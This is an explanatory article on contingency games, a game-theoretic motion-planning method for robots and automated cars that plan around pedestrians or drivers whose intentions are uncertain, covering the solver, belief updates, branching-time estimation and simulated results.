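# Contingency games: Andrea Bajcsy, Lasse Peters and colleagues on robots that plan around uncertain intentions

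## What problem were Bajcsy, Peters and their co-authors trying to solve?

A contingency game is a mathematical model that a robot can use to plan its motion among people or other robots whose intentions it does not yet know. The robot computes one course of action for the next moments and several continuations, one for each intention the others may turn out to have. The model belongs to motion planning, the branch of robotics that deals with how a machine should steer, accelerate and brake, and draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues introduced it in the journal article *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2024), after posting a preprint, *Contingency Games* (Peters et al.), in April 2023.

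Their example is a car and a jaywalker. A driver sees a pedestrian in the middle of the road, walking to the right. The pedestrian will probably carry on, in which case the driver need only slow down a little and pass behind them, on the left. But the pedestrian has just turned their head and may be about to walk back to the left, and then the driver must brake and pass on the right. The pedestrian's choice also depends on the car. They may cross at ease if they see it slowing, but wait or hurry if they see it coming fast. An experienced driver takes a foot off the accelerator and rolls forward, staying able to pass on either side until the pedestrian's steps show, in a second or two, which way they are going.

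To drive like this, a robot has to account for how it and the other agent influence each other while being uncertain of the other's aim. Some existing planners already handled the mutual influence, and some of those also partly handled the uncertainty.

### Why predicting first and planning second falls short

Robots in traffic usually rely on receding-horizon planning. The robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, checks where everyone is now, and plans again. It compares candidate plans using a cost function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, with lower numbers being better. For a car, the number might add up lost time, hard braking and closeness to other road users. Some requirements are too important to trade against lost time, so the designer writes them as constraints. For example, two road users may not occupy the same place at the same moment.

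Robots commonly account for other people by predicting first and planning second. The robot forecasts where the pedestrian will be, often by assuming that they keep their present velocity, and then finds the best path around the forecast. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, points out that the forecast is finished before the robot has chosen what to do, so it cannot include the pedestrian's response to that choice. In that forecast, the pedestrian walks at the same speed whether the robot brakes or accelerates. On a busy motorway, an automated car may never find a gap to merge into, because its forecast leaves out that other drivers make room.

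One could instead optimise everyone's motion together as a single problem. This captures how they influence each other, but as Peters points out, it also assumes that they all share one objective. Such a model can't represent drivers who nudge their way in or block others from doing so.

In a game, each participant, or player, has their own cost function. The game is dynamic if the players act over time and their actions change a shared situation, such as the positions and speeds of everyone on the road. In these games, unlike in chess, the players move simultaneously, they choose from a continuous range of steering and speed, one player's gain need not be another's loss, and players may not know the others' goals.

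With several cost functions there is no longer one best outcome, so the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one per player, in which nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own plan. On the road, a path is only allowed if nobody else is in the way, so each player's permitted plans also depend on the others' plans. The solution is then called a generalized Nash equilibrium. Computing one gives the car both a prediction of what the pedestrian will do and a plan for itself, each of which takes the other into account.

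### Two established responses to an unknown intent

To compute an equilibrium, the robot needs the other player's cost function, but a car isn't given a pedestrian's cost function. It can instead use a short list of possible intents, such as reaching the left or the right side of the road. Researchers usually write an intent as θ. The robot assigns a probability to each intent, and these probabilities form its belief, b(θ), which it revises as it observes the pedestrian's movement.

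The simplest way to use a belief is certainty-equivalent planning, which takes the most probable intent and plans as if it were certain. The resulting game is the easiest to solve, and many planners work this way. But in the jaywalker example, if the first observations favour the wrong intent, the car commits to passing on the side the pedestrian is about to return to. It will replan as the evidence changes, but by then it may be going too fast, or be too far over, to get out of the way.

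Fixed-uncertainty planning looks for one course of action that works for all the possible intents. The robot updates its belief between rounds of planning, but within each plan it treats that belief as fixed, as if it would learn nothing in the coming seconds. A car that plans as if it will never learn where the pedestrian is going has good reason to stop, so it brakes in situations where an experienced driver would see that the road is about to clear.

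Two earlier methods that Peters et al. place in this second group show how varied it is. In *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) considered a robot car coming up fast behind a slower car that may change lanes. They put several copies of the slower car into the game, one for each intent, and used the probability of each intent to determine which car should avoid the other. Formally, each copy is responsible for avoiding a collision, but the robot adds the copy's cost to its own, multiplied by the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that copy's intent. At a probability of 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so the robot takes great care not to disturb the copy. At 0.1 it is about 0.11, so the robot mostly ignores the copy and leaves it to avoid the collision.

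Bajcsy had approached the problem through safety. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), on which she was one of three equal first authors, presents a safety monitor that lets the planner drive but takes over when a collision is imminent. Such monitors are usually based on a zero-sum game, in which the human plays as if trying to hit the robot, and they guard against every movement a human could physically make. This keeps the robot safe but interrupts it often. Tian and colleagues reduced the interruptions by narrowing the set of movements. Their robot infers whether the human is leading or following, and how well the model fits that person, then discards movements it finds very improbable. When the human stops behaving as modelled, the monitor restores the discarded movements and returns to full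 caution.

That monitor still reasons about the worst case within the narrowed set. The cautious planner in the contingency-game paper instead minimises expected cost, which is the average over the intents weighted by the belief, and requires the plan to respect the constraints of every intent on the list. A worst-case (minimax) planner minimises the highest cost that any intent could bring. For example, suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the pedestrian going on and 0.1 to their turning back, and ignore for now how the pedestrian reacts.

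| Plan | Cost if the pedestrian goes on | Cost if the pedestrian turns back | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, pass on the left | 1 | collision | not permitted | not permitted |
| Roll past slowly | 2 | 10 (uncomfortably close) | 2.8 | 10 |
| Stop and wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The certainty-equivalent planner keeps its speed because it uses only the first column of costs. The minimax planner stops. The planner that minimises expected cost rolls past slowly, and would stop only if the probability of the pedestrian turning back rose above 0.375. It would never choose the first plan, however small that probability, because a collision under any listed intent breaks a constraint. This rule is stricter than that of Laine and colleagues, whose robot gives less and less weight to an intent as its probability falls. It is weaker than full worst-case protection because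 it covers only the behaviour predicted for the listed intents, rather than everything a pedestrian could do.

### Why not model the learning exactly?

Both responses ignore the fact that the uncertainty will shrink, which the experienced driver relies on. Peters et al. call this kind of uncertainty dynamic, meaning that it changes during the interaction as the robot observes the others, and partly because of the robot's own actions. For example, a car that creeps forward may prompt the pedestrian to show which way they are heading.

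A planner that solved this problem exactly would need a response for every belief it might come to hold, and so for every sequence of observations that could lead to one. In the simulated drives of Peters et al., the robot plans over 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. Even if it could observe only two different things at each step, there would be more than 33 million possible sequences, and real positions vary continuously. The robot's actions also affect what it will observe, and the pedestrian responds to them, so the planner has to work out both agents' actions together. Such games are generally intractable, especially when there are many possible beliefs and the rule for updating them is complicated.

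Approximations tend to lose information that matters for this problem. Some researchers make the computation manageable by describing the belief with a single bell curve. If a pedestrian is heading for either the left or the right side of the road, the curve would put the most likely destination somewhere in the middle, because it has only one peak. Peters et al. instead simplify how the robot learns. In their model, the belief stays the same until a chosen moment, the branching time, after which the robot knows the truth.

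### Contingency planning before games

The idea of keeping a second plan ready is much older than contingency games. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) traces its use in control engineering to route planners that allowed for blocked bottlenecks, and to a NASA scheduler for planetary rovers that planned for a low battery, a failed instrument or impassable ground.

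Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, applied contingency planning to the path of a single car among vehicles with unknown intentions. Their planner optimises several paths at once, all with the same first stretch, so the car can start driving before it is clear which one it will need. In simulation, the car drove more assertively than one that planned a single path and was no less safe overall.

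Alsterda and Gerdes use a toy problem to show why this beats a single cautious plan. A point moves steadily towards a barrier that is out of its way but could block its path at any time. A robust controller, which makes a single plan for the worst case, starts to swerve immediately, even though the barrier never moves. Their controller makes two plans, one for normal driving and one for the emergency, which share only the first command. With the probability of the emergency set to zero, it stays on course because it can confirm at each step that there is still room to escape.

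In these planners the other vehicle is an obstacle with several possible futures. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) let the robot affect which future occurs. They represent the other agent by a handful of policies, such as keeping speed, slowing down or changing lanes, and build a tree that branches into all of them at regular intervals. The robot's plan is a tree of the same shape. A predictive model sets the probability of each branch from the planned positions of both vehicles, so a different plan by the robot can make the other driver more or less likely to yield. Within a branch, however, the other agent follows a policy that depends only on its own state, so if that policy is to slow down, it slows down in the same way wherever the robot goes.

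A contingency game fills this gap by giving each possible pedestrian, the one heading left and the one heading right, a cost function to minimise given the robot's plan for that case. In each branch, the pedestrian and the car adjust their paths to each other. However, a contingency game holds the probabilities constant within each plan, while Chen and colleagues let the plan alter them, so the two methods capture different kinds of influence. A game also needs a cost function for everyone on the road. In their survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to errors in those functions among the main practical difficulties of all game-based contingency planning.

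### Who did what

The paper has seven authors: Lasse Peters, Andrea Bajcsy, Chih-Yuan Chiu, David Fridovich-Keil, Forrest Laine, Laura Ferranti and Javier Alonso-Mora. Peters was a doctoral researcher at Delft under Alonso-Mora and Ferranti, and Bajcsy had worked on the earlier safety monitor at the University of California, Berkeley. Peters's dissertation reprints the paper as its fourth chapter and includes a contribution statement, in which Peters credits Bajcsy with the initial idea of looking at contingency planning through game theory. Peters developed the mathematical framework, implemented the method and ran all the experiments. Peters and Bajcsy wrote the first draft with Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Laine, and all seven joined in the technical discussions and editing.

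*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* received the manuscript on 17 August 2023, accepted it on 20 December after one revision, and published it in 2024 in volume 9, number 3.

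## What is a contingency game, and how is it solved?

Peters and colleagues make three assumptions to keep the game small enough to solve while the robot is moving. First, only the robot is uncertain, and its list of possible intents is finite. The pedestrian knows where they are going and acts rationally, meaning they minimise their own cost. Second, the robot has an estimate of the branching time, t_b, counted in time steps. Third, the robot's belief does not change until t_b, when it becomes certainty about one intent.

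These assumptions apply only within a single round of planning. Between rounds, the robot updates its belief and can re-estimate t_b. For example, a car might assign 50% each to left and right in one round, then 70% to right in the next. The first round's plan doesn't include this 70% belief, because in that plan the belief changes directly from 50% to certainty.

### One robot, several hypothetical pedestrians

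For the jaywalker, the planner makes two copies of the scene, one for each side of the road the pedestrian may be heading for. Both copies start from the current positions of the car and the pedestrian. Each copy contains a trajectory for each of them, which lists positions, speeds and control inputs at every time step up to the planning horizon, T. The car's two trajectories are x_left and x_right, and the pedestrian's are y_left and y_right.

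The car chooses x_left and x_right together. It minimises its expected cost,

b(left) · J(x_left, y_left) + b(right) · J(x_right, y_right),

where J is the car's cost function. Each of its trajectories must satisfy the constraints of its own copy. In the simulations of Peters and colleagues, for example, the car has to pass behind the pedestrian, never between the pedestrian and the side they are walking to. The car must also obey the contingency constraint, which makes its first t_b − 1 control inputs identical in both copies. With steps of 0.2 seconds and a branching time of 6, the car has to steer and accelerate in the same way in both copies for five steps, or one second. Because both copies start from the same state, identical inputs also produce identical positions, so the two trajectories form a single trunk that splits at t_b.

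In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) write the contingency constraint as an equation for every pair of intents and treat inputs as shared up to and including t_b. Their trunk is therefore one step longer for the same t_b, which matters only when comparing numbers between the two papers.

Each hypothetical pedestrian solves a smaller problem. The one heading left chooses y_left to minimise their own cost, J_left(x_left, y_left), subject to their own constraints. This problem doesn't include a belief or x_right, because a pedestrian heading left knows their own intent and will only meet the car's plan for that case. There is only one real pedestrian, but the car doesn't know which way they are heading, so its opening moves have to suit both possibilities.

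The two hypothetical pedestrians still affect each other indirectly. If the pedestrian heading right would step into the car's path, the car has to start more slowly in both copies, which gives the pedestrian heading left more room to cross.

A solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium of all these problems together. The car's pair (x_left, x_right) must be a best choice given both y_left and y_right, y_left must be a best choice given x_left, and y_right must be a best choice given x_right.

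The players in this equilibrium choose whole trajectories. Laine and colleagues instead used a feedback equilibrium, in which each player chooses a rule for how to act at each later step, whatever state arises. Computing it means solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each time step. In a contingency game, the car's later actions depend only on which intent turns out to be true, and the car replans often to deal with other surprises.

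With several uncertain agents, θ stands for a combination of intents, one per agent, and the planner needs a copy of the scene for every combination. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulate a car overtaking among four others with two possible intents each, which makes 16 copies. The belief must also give each combination a probability. Schweppe and Schmuck assume the agents' intents are independent, so they can calculate this by multiplying the separate probabilities.

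### What the branching time and the belief do to the plan

If t_b = 1, the car has no inputs to share, so the contingency constraint disappears and the two copies become separate games. The belief no longer affects the trajectories, because multiplying a cost by a positive number doesn't change which trajectory minimizes it. The results are the certainty-equivalent solutions, one for each intent. The car can't follow both, since they may require different inputs at the first step, so it has to pick one, usually the one for the more probable intent. If the two intents are equally likely in the jaywalker example, a car that commits to the plan for a pedestrian heading left has a 50% chance of being on a collision course.

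If t_b = T, the car never branches, because the constraint covers all T − 1 moves between the trajectory's T positions. This is fixed-uncertainty planning, in which the car must find one sequence of inputs that respects the constraints of both copies. It plans to slow down hard because the pedestrian might block either side of the road. The method of Laine and colleagues makes the same assumption but differs from this game with t_b = T because it uses odds as weights and looks for a feedback equilibrium.

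Between these limits, the belief determines how far the shared opening moves favour each intent. Peters and colleagues held t_b constant and computed plans for five beliefs. When the belief put all the probability on one intent, the car's plan matched that of an ordinary game with that intent known. When the belief made it likely that the pedestrian would go left but possible that they would go right, the car planned to inch forward on a line that favoured the first case, with a separate continuation for the second.

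The car's plan must fully satisfy the constraints even for unlikely intents. If there is a 1% chance that the pedestrian will turn back, the car cannot make any opening move that would leave it unable to avoid them.

To measure the effect of t_b, Peters and colleagues placed the pedestrian at 70 starting positions on a grid and computed a plan for each value of t_b from 1 to 25, the full horizon. On average, plans that branched at step 5 had a lower cost than plans that never branched. Their cost was especially low when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because the pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, whichever way they went.

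This test was open-loop: it compared the costs of plans without having the robot carry them out and replan. Each plan's cost was also calculated assuming that the robot will know the intent at t_b. The result therefore measures the benefit to the planner of knowing the intent early, and does not justify setting t_b to 5 when the evidence will arrive later.

### A worked example with two inputs

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows where the saving comes from. It is an illustration, not an experiment from the paper, and it freezes the human's reaction, so that the robot is planning alone. The robot has two inputs, u1 and u2, and should end up at a goal g, which is either +1 or −1. Think of these as the gaps to the left and right of the pedestrian. The robot's cost is

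(u1 + u2 − g)² + u1² + u2²,

which penalises missing the goal and making large moves.

If the robot knew the goal, it would set both inputs to g/3, at a cost of 1/3. If it instead gives even odds to the two goals and learns the true one after its first move, the best first input is 0, and the second is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the goal. The cost is 1/2 in either case. A robot that expected to learn nothing would set both inputs to 0, and missing the goal would add a cost of 1. A robot that assumed the goal was +1 would start with 1/3 and adjust its second input if it turned out to be wrong. Its cost would be 1/3 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, an average of 2/3.

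| How the robot plans | Expected cost, 50% belief in +1 | Expected cost, 80% belief in +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares both inputs between the goals | 1 | 0.76 |
| Shares only the first input | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gambles on +1, then corrects | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Knows the goal from the start | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With 80% belief in +1, the contingency plan starts with an input of 0.2, which is towards the likelier goal but smaller than the gambler's 1/3. At this level of belief the gambler does almost as well, because it is usually right and correcting a mistake takes only some extra effort. On a road, however, it may be impossible to correct a wrong first move safely.

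For a robot planning alone, branching later can never reduce the expected cost, because it only removes options. For example, if a plan's branches share their first five inputs, they also share their first two, so the robot could have chosen the same plan with the earlier branching time.

This guarantee fails once other people react. In another invented example, the car has a single input u and the cost (u − g)² + 2v, where v is how much the pedestrian gets in its way. Suppose the pedestrian's best response is v = u², so that a sharper move by the car causes more interference. If the car can plan separately for g = +1 and g = −1, it sets u = g, the pedestrian responds with v = 1, and the car's cost is 2. If it has to use the same input for both goals, and they are equally likely, it sets u = 0, the pedestrian responds with v = 0, and the expected cost is 1.

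The car does worse with more freedom because, under a Nash equilibrium, it treats the pedestrian's plan as fixed when it looks for a better plan of its own, so it doesn't count the interference its move will cause. The mathematics of the game therefore doesn't guarantee the lower average cost at t_b = 5 in the jaywalker test, which is an empirical finding about those crossings.

### From the game to a problem that existing software can solve

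The hand calculation worked because there was one decision-maker and no obstacle. In the full game, the planner has to find the best choices for the car and all the hypothetical pedestrians at the same time, with collision constraints between them. Peters and colleagues convert this into a mixed complementarity problem, a standard form for which solvers already exist. Their software does this automatically from the user's description of the dynamics, costs, constraints and beliefs.

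The conversion starts by combining each player's cost and constraints into one formula, a Lagrangian. Let h_θ stand for the car's constraints under intent θ and k_θ for the pedestrian's, written so that a value of zero or more means that the player satisfies them. Let c stand for the differences between the car's inputs that ought to match. Then the Lagrangians are

Car: L = Σ_θ [ b(θ) · J(x_θ, y_θ) − λ_θ · h_θ(x_θ, y_θ) ] + ρ · c

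Pedestrian with intent θ: L_θ = J_θ(x_θ, y_θ) − μ_θ · k_θ(x_θ, y_θ)

The new unknowns λ, μ and ρ are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimal cost would change if a constraint were relaxed slightly. In the two-input example at even odds, raising the shared first input slightly above 0 would reduce the weighted cost for the goal +1 at a rate of 0.5 and increase the weighted cost for −1 at the same rate. The multiplier ρ on the contingency constraint, which measures how strongly the two branches favor opposite changes to the first input, is therefore 0.5.

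The next step is to write down the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which must hold at a best choice. The slope of each player's Lagrangian must be zero, so that no small change in that player's trajectory improves it. Every constraint must hold. The multiplier on an inequality such as collision avoidance can't be negative, and it can be positive only when the constraint is tight. If the car is well clear of the pedestrian, the multiplier is zero. If the car is passing at exactly the minimum distance, the multiplier may be positive, because a slightly smaller minimum would allow a better path.

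A mixed complementarity problem pairs each unknown with a function and gives the unknown a lower and an upper bound. If the unknown lies strictly between its bounds, its function must be zero. At the lower bound, the function must be zero or positive, and at the upper bound, zero or negative. With suitable bounds, these rules reproduce the KKT conditions:

| Unknown | Bounds | Paired function | Resulting condition |
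|---|---|---|---|
| Car's trajectory x_θ | none | slope of L with respect to x_θ | the slope is zero |
| Pedestrian's trajectory y_θ | none | slope of L_θ with respect to y_θ | the slope is zero |
| Car's multipliers λ_θ | 0 or more | h_θ | the constraint holds, and its price is zero unless it is tight |
| Pedestrian's multipliers μ_θ | 0 or more | k_θ | the same, for the pedestrian |
| Multiplier ρ | none | c | the car's inputs match before t_b |

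The first four rows appear once for every intent. The last row appears once and links the intents, so the conditions for all of them form one large system instead of a separate problem for each intent.

The players' physical dynamics also enter as constraints. The example in Fridovich-Keil's *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* (2026) is a lane change by two cars. Equations link each car's position and speed at one step to those at the next, inequalities limit how hard it can accelerate or steer, and another inequality keeps the cars apart. Both cars share this last constraint, and Fridovich-Keil gives it one multiplier that appears in both Lagrangians. Peters does the same in an earlier chapter of the dissertation and explains that this makes the players equally responsible for avoiding a collision. The general equations for contingency games instead give each player separate multipliers.

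To compute a solution, Peters and colleagues point to PATH, a solver that Dirkse and Ferris described in 1995 and that Schweppe and Schmuck call the de facto standard for such problems. PATH is closed-source, so Fridovich-Keil wrote an open alternative, whose method is easier to follow. The system is awkward to solve because each constraint must either be tight or have a Lagrange multiplier of zero, and which of these applies isn't known in advance. Fridovich-Keil's solver first replaces this rule with a smoother one, in which the constraint's slack times its multiplier equals a small positive number. It solves this version by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces curved equations with straight-line approximations. Then it shrinks the number towards zero and solves again, starting from the previous answer.

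### Why the answer is only a candidate

The KKT conditions are necessary for an equilibrium if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition that excludes certain degenerate cases. They are not sufficient, because a slope of zero can occur at a maximum as well as a minimum.

Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a round pillar, and the robot has stopped against the near side. This position satisfies the KKT conditions because the robot can't move forward and, at that exact point, the slope of its distance to the goal is zero in both sideways directions. But it is the worst point on the pillar's edge, since moving around the pillar either way brings the robot closer to its goal.

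Second-order conditions use curvature to detect such cases. Peters describes the test as checking that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction the constraints allow. In the two-input example, the cost curves upwards everywhere, so the solution is certain to be the best one. That certainty is lost with collision avoidance, because the space around a person or a car is not convex, so a straight line between two safe positions can pass through the person or car. In a game, the solution has to pass the test for each player's own problem, with the other players' trajectories held fixed.

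A solution that passes is a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain by making a small change to their own trajectory, though a large change might still help. For example, a car going round the longer side of an obstacle may be unable to improve its path with small adjustments, even though the other side would be quicker. Peters and colleagues settle for local equilibria because finding a global one is generally intractable.

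Papers differ in how carefully they describe a solver's output. Fridovich-Keil calls the solution of the complementarity problem a generalized Nash equilibrium, although the lane-change example in the same paper is not convex and so needs the further check. Lechardoy and colleagues, whose solver also uses KKT conditions, call its output a "stationary equilibrium candidate".

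## How does the robot judge when it will know, and did the method work?

On the road, the robot has to keep estimating its belief and the branching time as it drives. Peters and colleagues do this in a loop that runs at every time step:

1. The robot solves the game with its current belief and branching time, which gives it a plan and, for each intent, a predicted path for the pedestrian.
2. It applies the first control input of the plan.
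3. It observes where the pedestrian went and updates its belief.
4. It estimates t_b again from the new belief and the latest predictions, then returns to the first step.

The branching time is always at least 2, so the robot never has to pick a branch before it applies the first input.

### Updating the belief

The robot interprets the pedestrian's movements by comparing them with the game's predictions. People don't follow these predictions exactly, so Peters and colleagues assume that the pedestrian's next state follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on the predicted state, with variance σ². They treat σ² as a measure of human irrationality, with a smaller value meaning that people follow the predictions more closely.

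Let d_θ be the distance between the observed state and the one predicted for intent θ. Bayes' rule then gives

new b(θ) = b(θ) · exp(−d_θ² / 2σ²) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same product over all intents, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the pedestrian going left or right, and the two predicted positions for the next step are 10 cm apart. If σ² is 0.01 square metres (a standard deviation of 10 cm) and the pedestrian is then seen exactly at the left-hand position, the belief in left rises from 50% to 62%. With σ² at 0.002, the same observation raises it to 92%. If a pedestrian who is heading left sways to the right-hand position, the belief in left falls, so the first few observations can mislead the car.

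### Estimating the branching time

The sooner the predicted paths separate, the sooner the robot can expect to tell the intents apart. Peters and colleagues base a heuristic on this idea. For each intent, the robot takes the pedestrian's predicted states from the previous game solution and runs them through the belief update as if it had observed them. It counts how many states it needs before the belief is nearly certain. The largest count becomes t_b, so the plan stays shared until even the intent that takes longest to recognise should be clear.

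"Nearly certain" refers to the entropy of the belief,

H = −Σ_θ b(θ) log b(θ),

with the number of intents as the base of the logarithm. Entropy is 1 when all intents are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Peters and colleagues set the threshold at 1/4, which for two intents means a belief of about 96% in one of them. A lower threshold makes the robot more cautious, because it expects to wait longer for its answer. They tried a range of values and chose the one that performed best.

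In an invented example, two intents are equally likely at first, and their predicted positions are 0.1(k − 1) metres apart at state k. Both paths start from the pedestrian's current position, so the first state does not help distinguish them. Each later state multiplies the odds in favour of the true intent by exp(d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two predictions at that state.

| State k | Distance between predictions | Belief in the true intent, σ² = 0.01 | Belief in the true intent, σ² = 0.002 |
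|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1 m | 62% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the larger variance, the belief first passes 96% at state 4, so t_b is 4, and the car's plans share three inputs. With the smaller variance, t_b is 3 and the plans share two inputs.

The heuristic takes little computation because it makes two simplifications. It assumes the human is perfectly rational, so the imagined observations lie exactly on the predicted path. It also assumes the human does not replan, which saves the robot from solving new games to estimate t_b. Either assumption can make the estimate too early. In the example with σ² = 0.01, suppose the pedestrian's real positions scatter independently around the prediction with that variance. The car would then still be less than 96% sure of the true intent at state 4 about 15% of the time.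 And if the pedestrian slows down to see what the car will do, the two paths may separate later than the previous solution predicted.

The formula also has a gap, because low entropy means the robot is confident, not that it is right. Suppose the car in the example is already 99% sure of left, again with σ² = 0.01. When it imagines the pedestrian going right, one step of contrary evidence leaves it 98% sure of left. That still counts as nearly certain, so the heuristic returns t_b = 2. The car would need the imagined observations up to state 5 to become 96% sure of right.

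### Branching too early or too late

If t_b is too late, the robot drives more like a fixed-uncertainty planner. If t_b is too early, the robot counts on information that won't have arrived, and it may reach the branching point still unsure of the intent, where no single course of action is safe for both possibilities.

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had already worked on finding a safe time in advance. They treat the robot's learning as a system that the human steers. Its state consists of the human's physical state and the robot's belief, and every human action changes both. Working backwards from the end of a time horizon, they compute the longest that a human could keep the robot from becoming 90% confident of the true intent. A human free to do anything could abandon that intent to mislead the robot, so they allow only actions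 with a probability of at least 0.27 under it. They repeat the calculation for every intent and branch at the longest resulting time. This test requires confidence in the true intent, so it avoids the gap in the entropy heuristic.

They tested this on a simulated car turning left at a junction while an oncoming car might either go straight or turn left too. With even odds at the start, a planner that branched after about 0.33 seconds collided, and the two cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 metres at their closest. When the initial belief favoured the wrong intent, the average overlap grew to 1.55 metres. Branching at the computed worst-case time left average gaps of 0.55 and 0.54 metres in the same two conditions. It was also more efficient than guarding against both intents throughout. With even odds, it left the car 3.42 metres from its goal, compared with 6.88 metres for the fully cautious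 planner. However, the gaps varied between runs by more than their average size, so some runs may still have ended in collisions.

The calculation becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows, and Bajcsy and colleagues kept to small problems. They also model a human who chooses actions without regard to the robot. In a contingency game the pedestrian responds to the car, so the time needed to recognise an intent depends on how the car drives. Peters and colleagues leave open the theory of how to choose t_b in that setting, and offer their heuristic as a way to test whether anticipating certainty is useful.

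### The simulated drives

In an earlier version of the paper, Peters and colleagues had the robot replan once, at t_b, after they revealed the true intent to it. The new plan continued the matching branch of the old one, and the cost was exactly as planned. A planner that had not anticipated the information changed course after receiving it. The test confirmed that the contingency plan was consistent, but the robot had been told the true intent at the time it had planned for. In the published experiments, the robot had to infer the intent itself and replan at every step.

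Those experiments used the jaywalker scenario and a three-player highway scenario. On the highway, the robot car tried to overtake a human-driven car, with slower traffic ahead of them both. The human driver might stay in lane or change lanes, and the robot was not allowed to pass on the side of the lane the driver was aiming for. Each interaction lasted 6 seconds, and the robot always started with even odds on the two possible intents. Peters and colleagues repeated the interactions from 70 starting states for each of the other agents and for each true intent.

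They also varied σ² to change how quickly the robot could learn. According to the plots in Peters's dissertation, the five values range from 0.002 to 0.018 for the crossing and from 0.002 to 0.034 for the overtaking. If these are in square metres, the largest standard deviation is about 18 cm.

Six planners took part, all replanning at every step:

| Planner | Branching time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
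| Certainty-equivalent game | 1 | the most probable intent is the true one |
| Fixed-uncertainty game | 25 | the robot learns nothing within the horizon |
| Predict-then-plan control | none | the others keep their present velocity |
| Contingency game, constant t_b | 2 | the robot will know after one more input |
| Contingency game, heuristic | estimated each round | the robot will know when the imagined observations settle the matter |
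| Contingency game, "oracle" | found in hindsight | the robot will know when it became certain in a trial run |

The oracle could not work on a real road because it needs to know the true intent. Peters and colleagues simulated the interaction once with a provisional branching time, noted when the belief became certain, and used that moment as the branching time in a second run. This method is imperfect because changing the branching time changes how the car drives, and so how the other agents respond.

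### Safety and cost

The two planners that rely on a single prediction, the certainty-equivalent game and predict-then-plan control, failed significantly more often than the other four, which all stayed below 1% failures at every noise level. In the crossing, 70 starting positions and two intents make 140 interactions per noise level, so a rate below 1% means one failure at most. That is too few to rank these four by safety, but the results support the claim that planning for both intents is much safer than planning for only one.

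To illustrate the difference, Peters and colleagues picked one interaction from each of the two scenarios. In both, the first observations favoured the wrong intent. The certainty-equivalent planner committed to that intent and collided. The fixed-uncertainty planner braked hard and accelerated only once the intent was clear, while the contingency planner avoided most of that braking and stayed safe. In the overtaking run, the robot became certain at step 15, about three seconds in.

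A constant t_b of 2 was also safe, which is surprising given the collisions that early branching caused at the junction. One likely reason is that the junction planner penalized collisions but could trade that penalty against other objectives, whereas a contingency game forbids collisions under every listed intent. With t_b = 2, the robot's next input must leave a safe continuation for each intent, and the robot checks this again 0.2 seconds later. This doesn't guarantee safety, because each plan only ensures that the robot could respond safely if it knew the intent after one step. If it still doesn't know, there may be no second input that is safe for both intents.

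Contingency games with the heuristic had lower costs than the fixed-uncertainty game in both scenarios. This advantage depended on estimating t_b, because the version with a constant t_b of 2 had higher costs than the heuristic. This may be because a car that always expects to resolve its uncertainty in the next moment keeps putting off braking. The cost function penalises the square of each control input, so braking late and hard increases the cost. Two steps of braking at strength 1 add 2, while one step at strength 2 adds 4. However, the heuristic benefited from a tuned threshold, and a constant t_b of 3 or 4 might have performed better than 2.

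The oracle had the lowest costs of the contingency planners, so a better estimate of t_b would make the method more efficient. The published results are plots, and their scales give only a rough idea of the values. The failure axis is marked up to 15%, and the cost axes from 12.5 to 17.5 for the crossing and from 2 to 6 for the overtaking. These costs combine control effort with distance from a goal or lane, so they don't directly measure time saved.

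Peters and colleagues averaged the costs over successful runs only. This makes a planner that fails often look better than it is, because its most difficult interactions are left out of its average. The certainty-equivalent and predict-then-plan costs are therefore hard to compare with the others. The problem affects the comparison between contingency games and the fixed-uncertainty game much less, because both completed more than 99% of their runs.

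### The people in the simulations

Peters and colleagues simulated people's behaviour by solving the same kind of game that the robot solves. The robot therefore had an accurate model of what each person wanted and how they would weigh it against effort. A real pedestrian may keep farther from cars than the model assumes, or may not optimise anything. Such errors would affect both the robot's planned path and its belief about the person's intentions, because it uses the same predictions for both.

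In these tests, the true intent was always one of the two the robot considered, and it stayed the same throughout each run. The tests did not include the worry in the paper's opening example, a jaywalker who sets off to the right and then changes their mind.

An intent missing from the list can make the robot confidently wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed intents. Suppose the car expects the pedestrian to move 30 cm to the right in the next step if they go on, or 10 cm to the left if they turn back. If the pedestrian stops instead, they are 30 cm from the first prediction and 10 cm from the second. Starting from even odds, with σ² = 0.01, the car becomes 98% sure that they are turning back.

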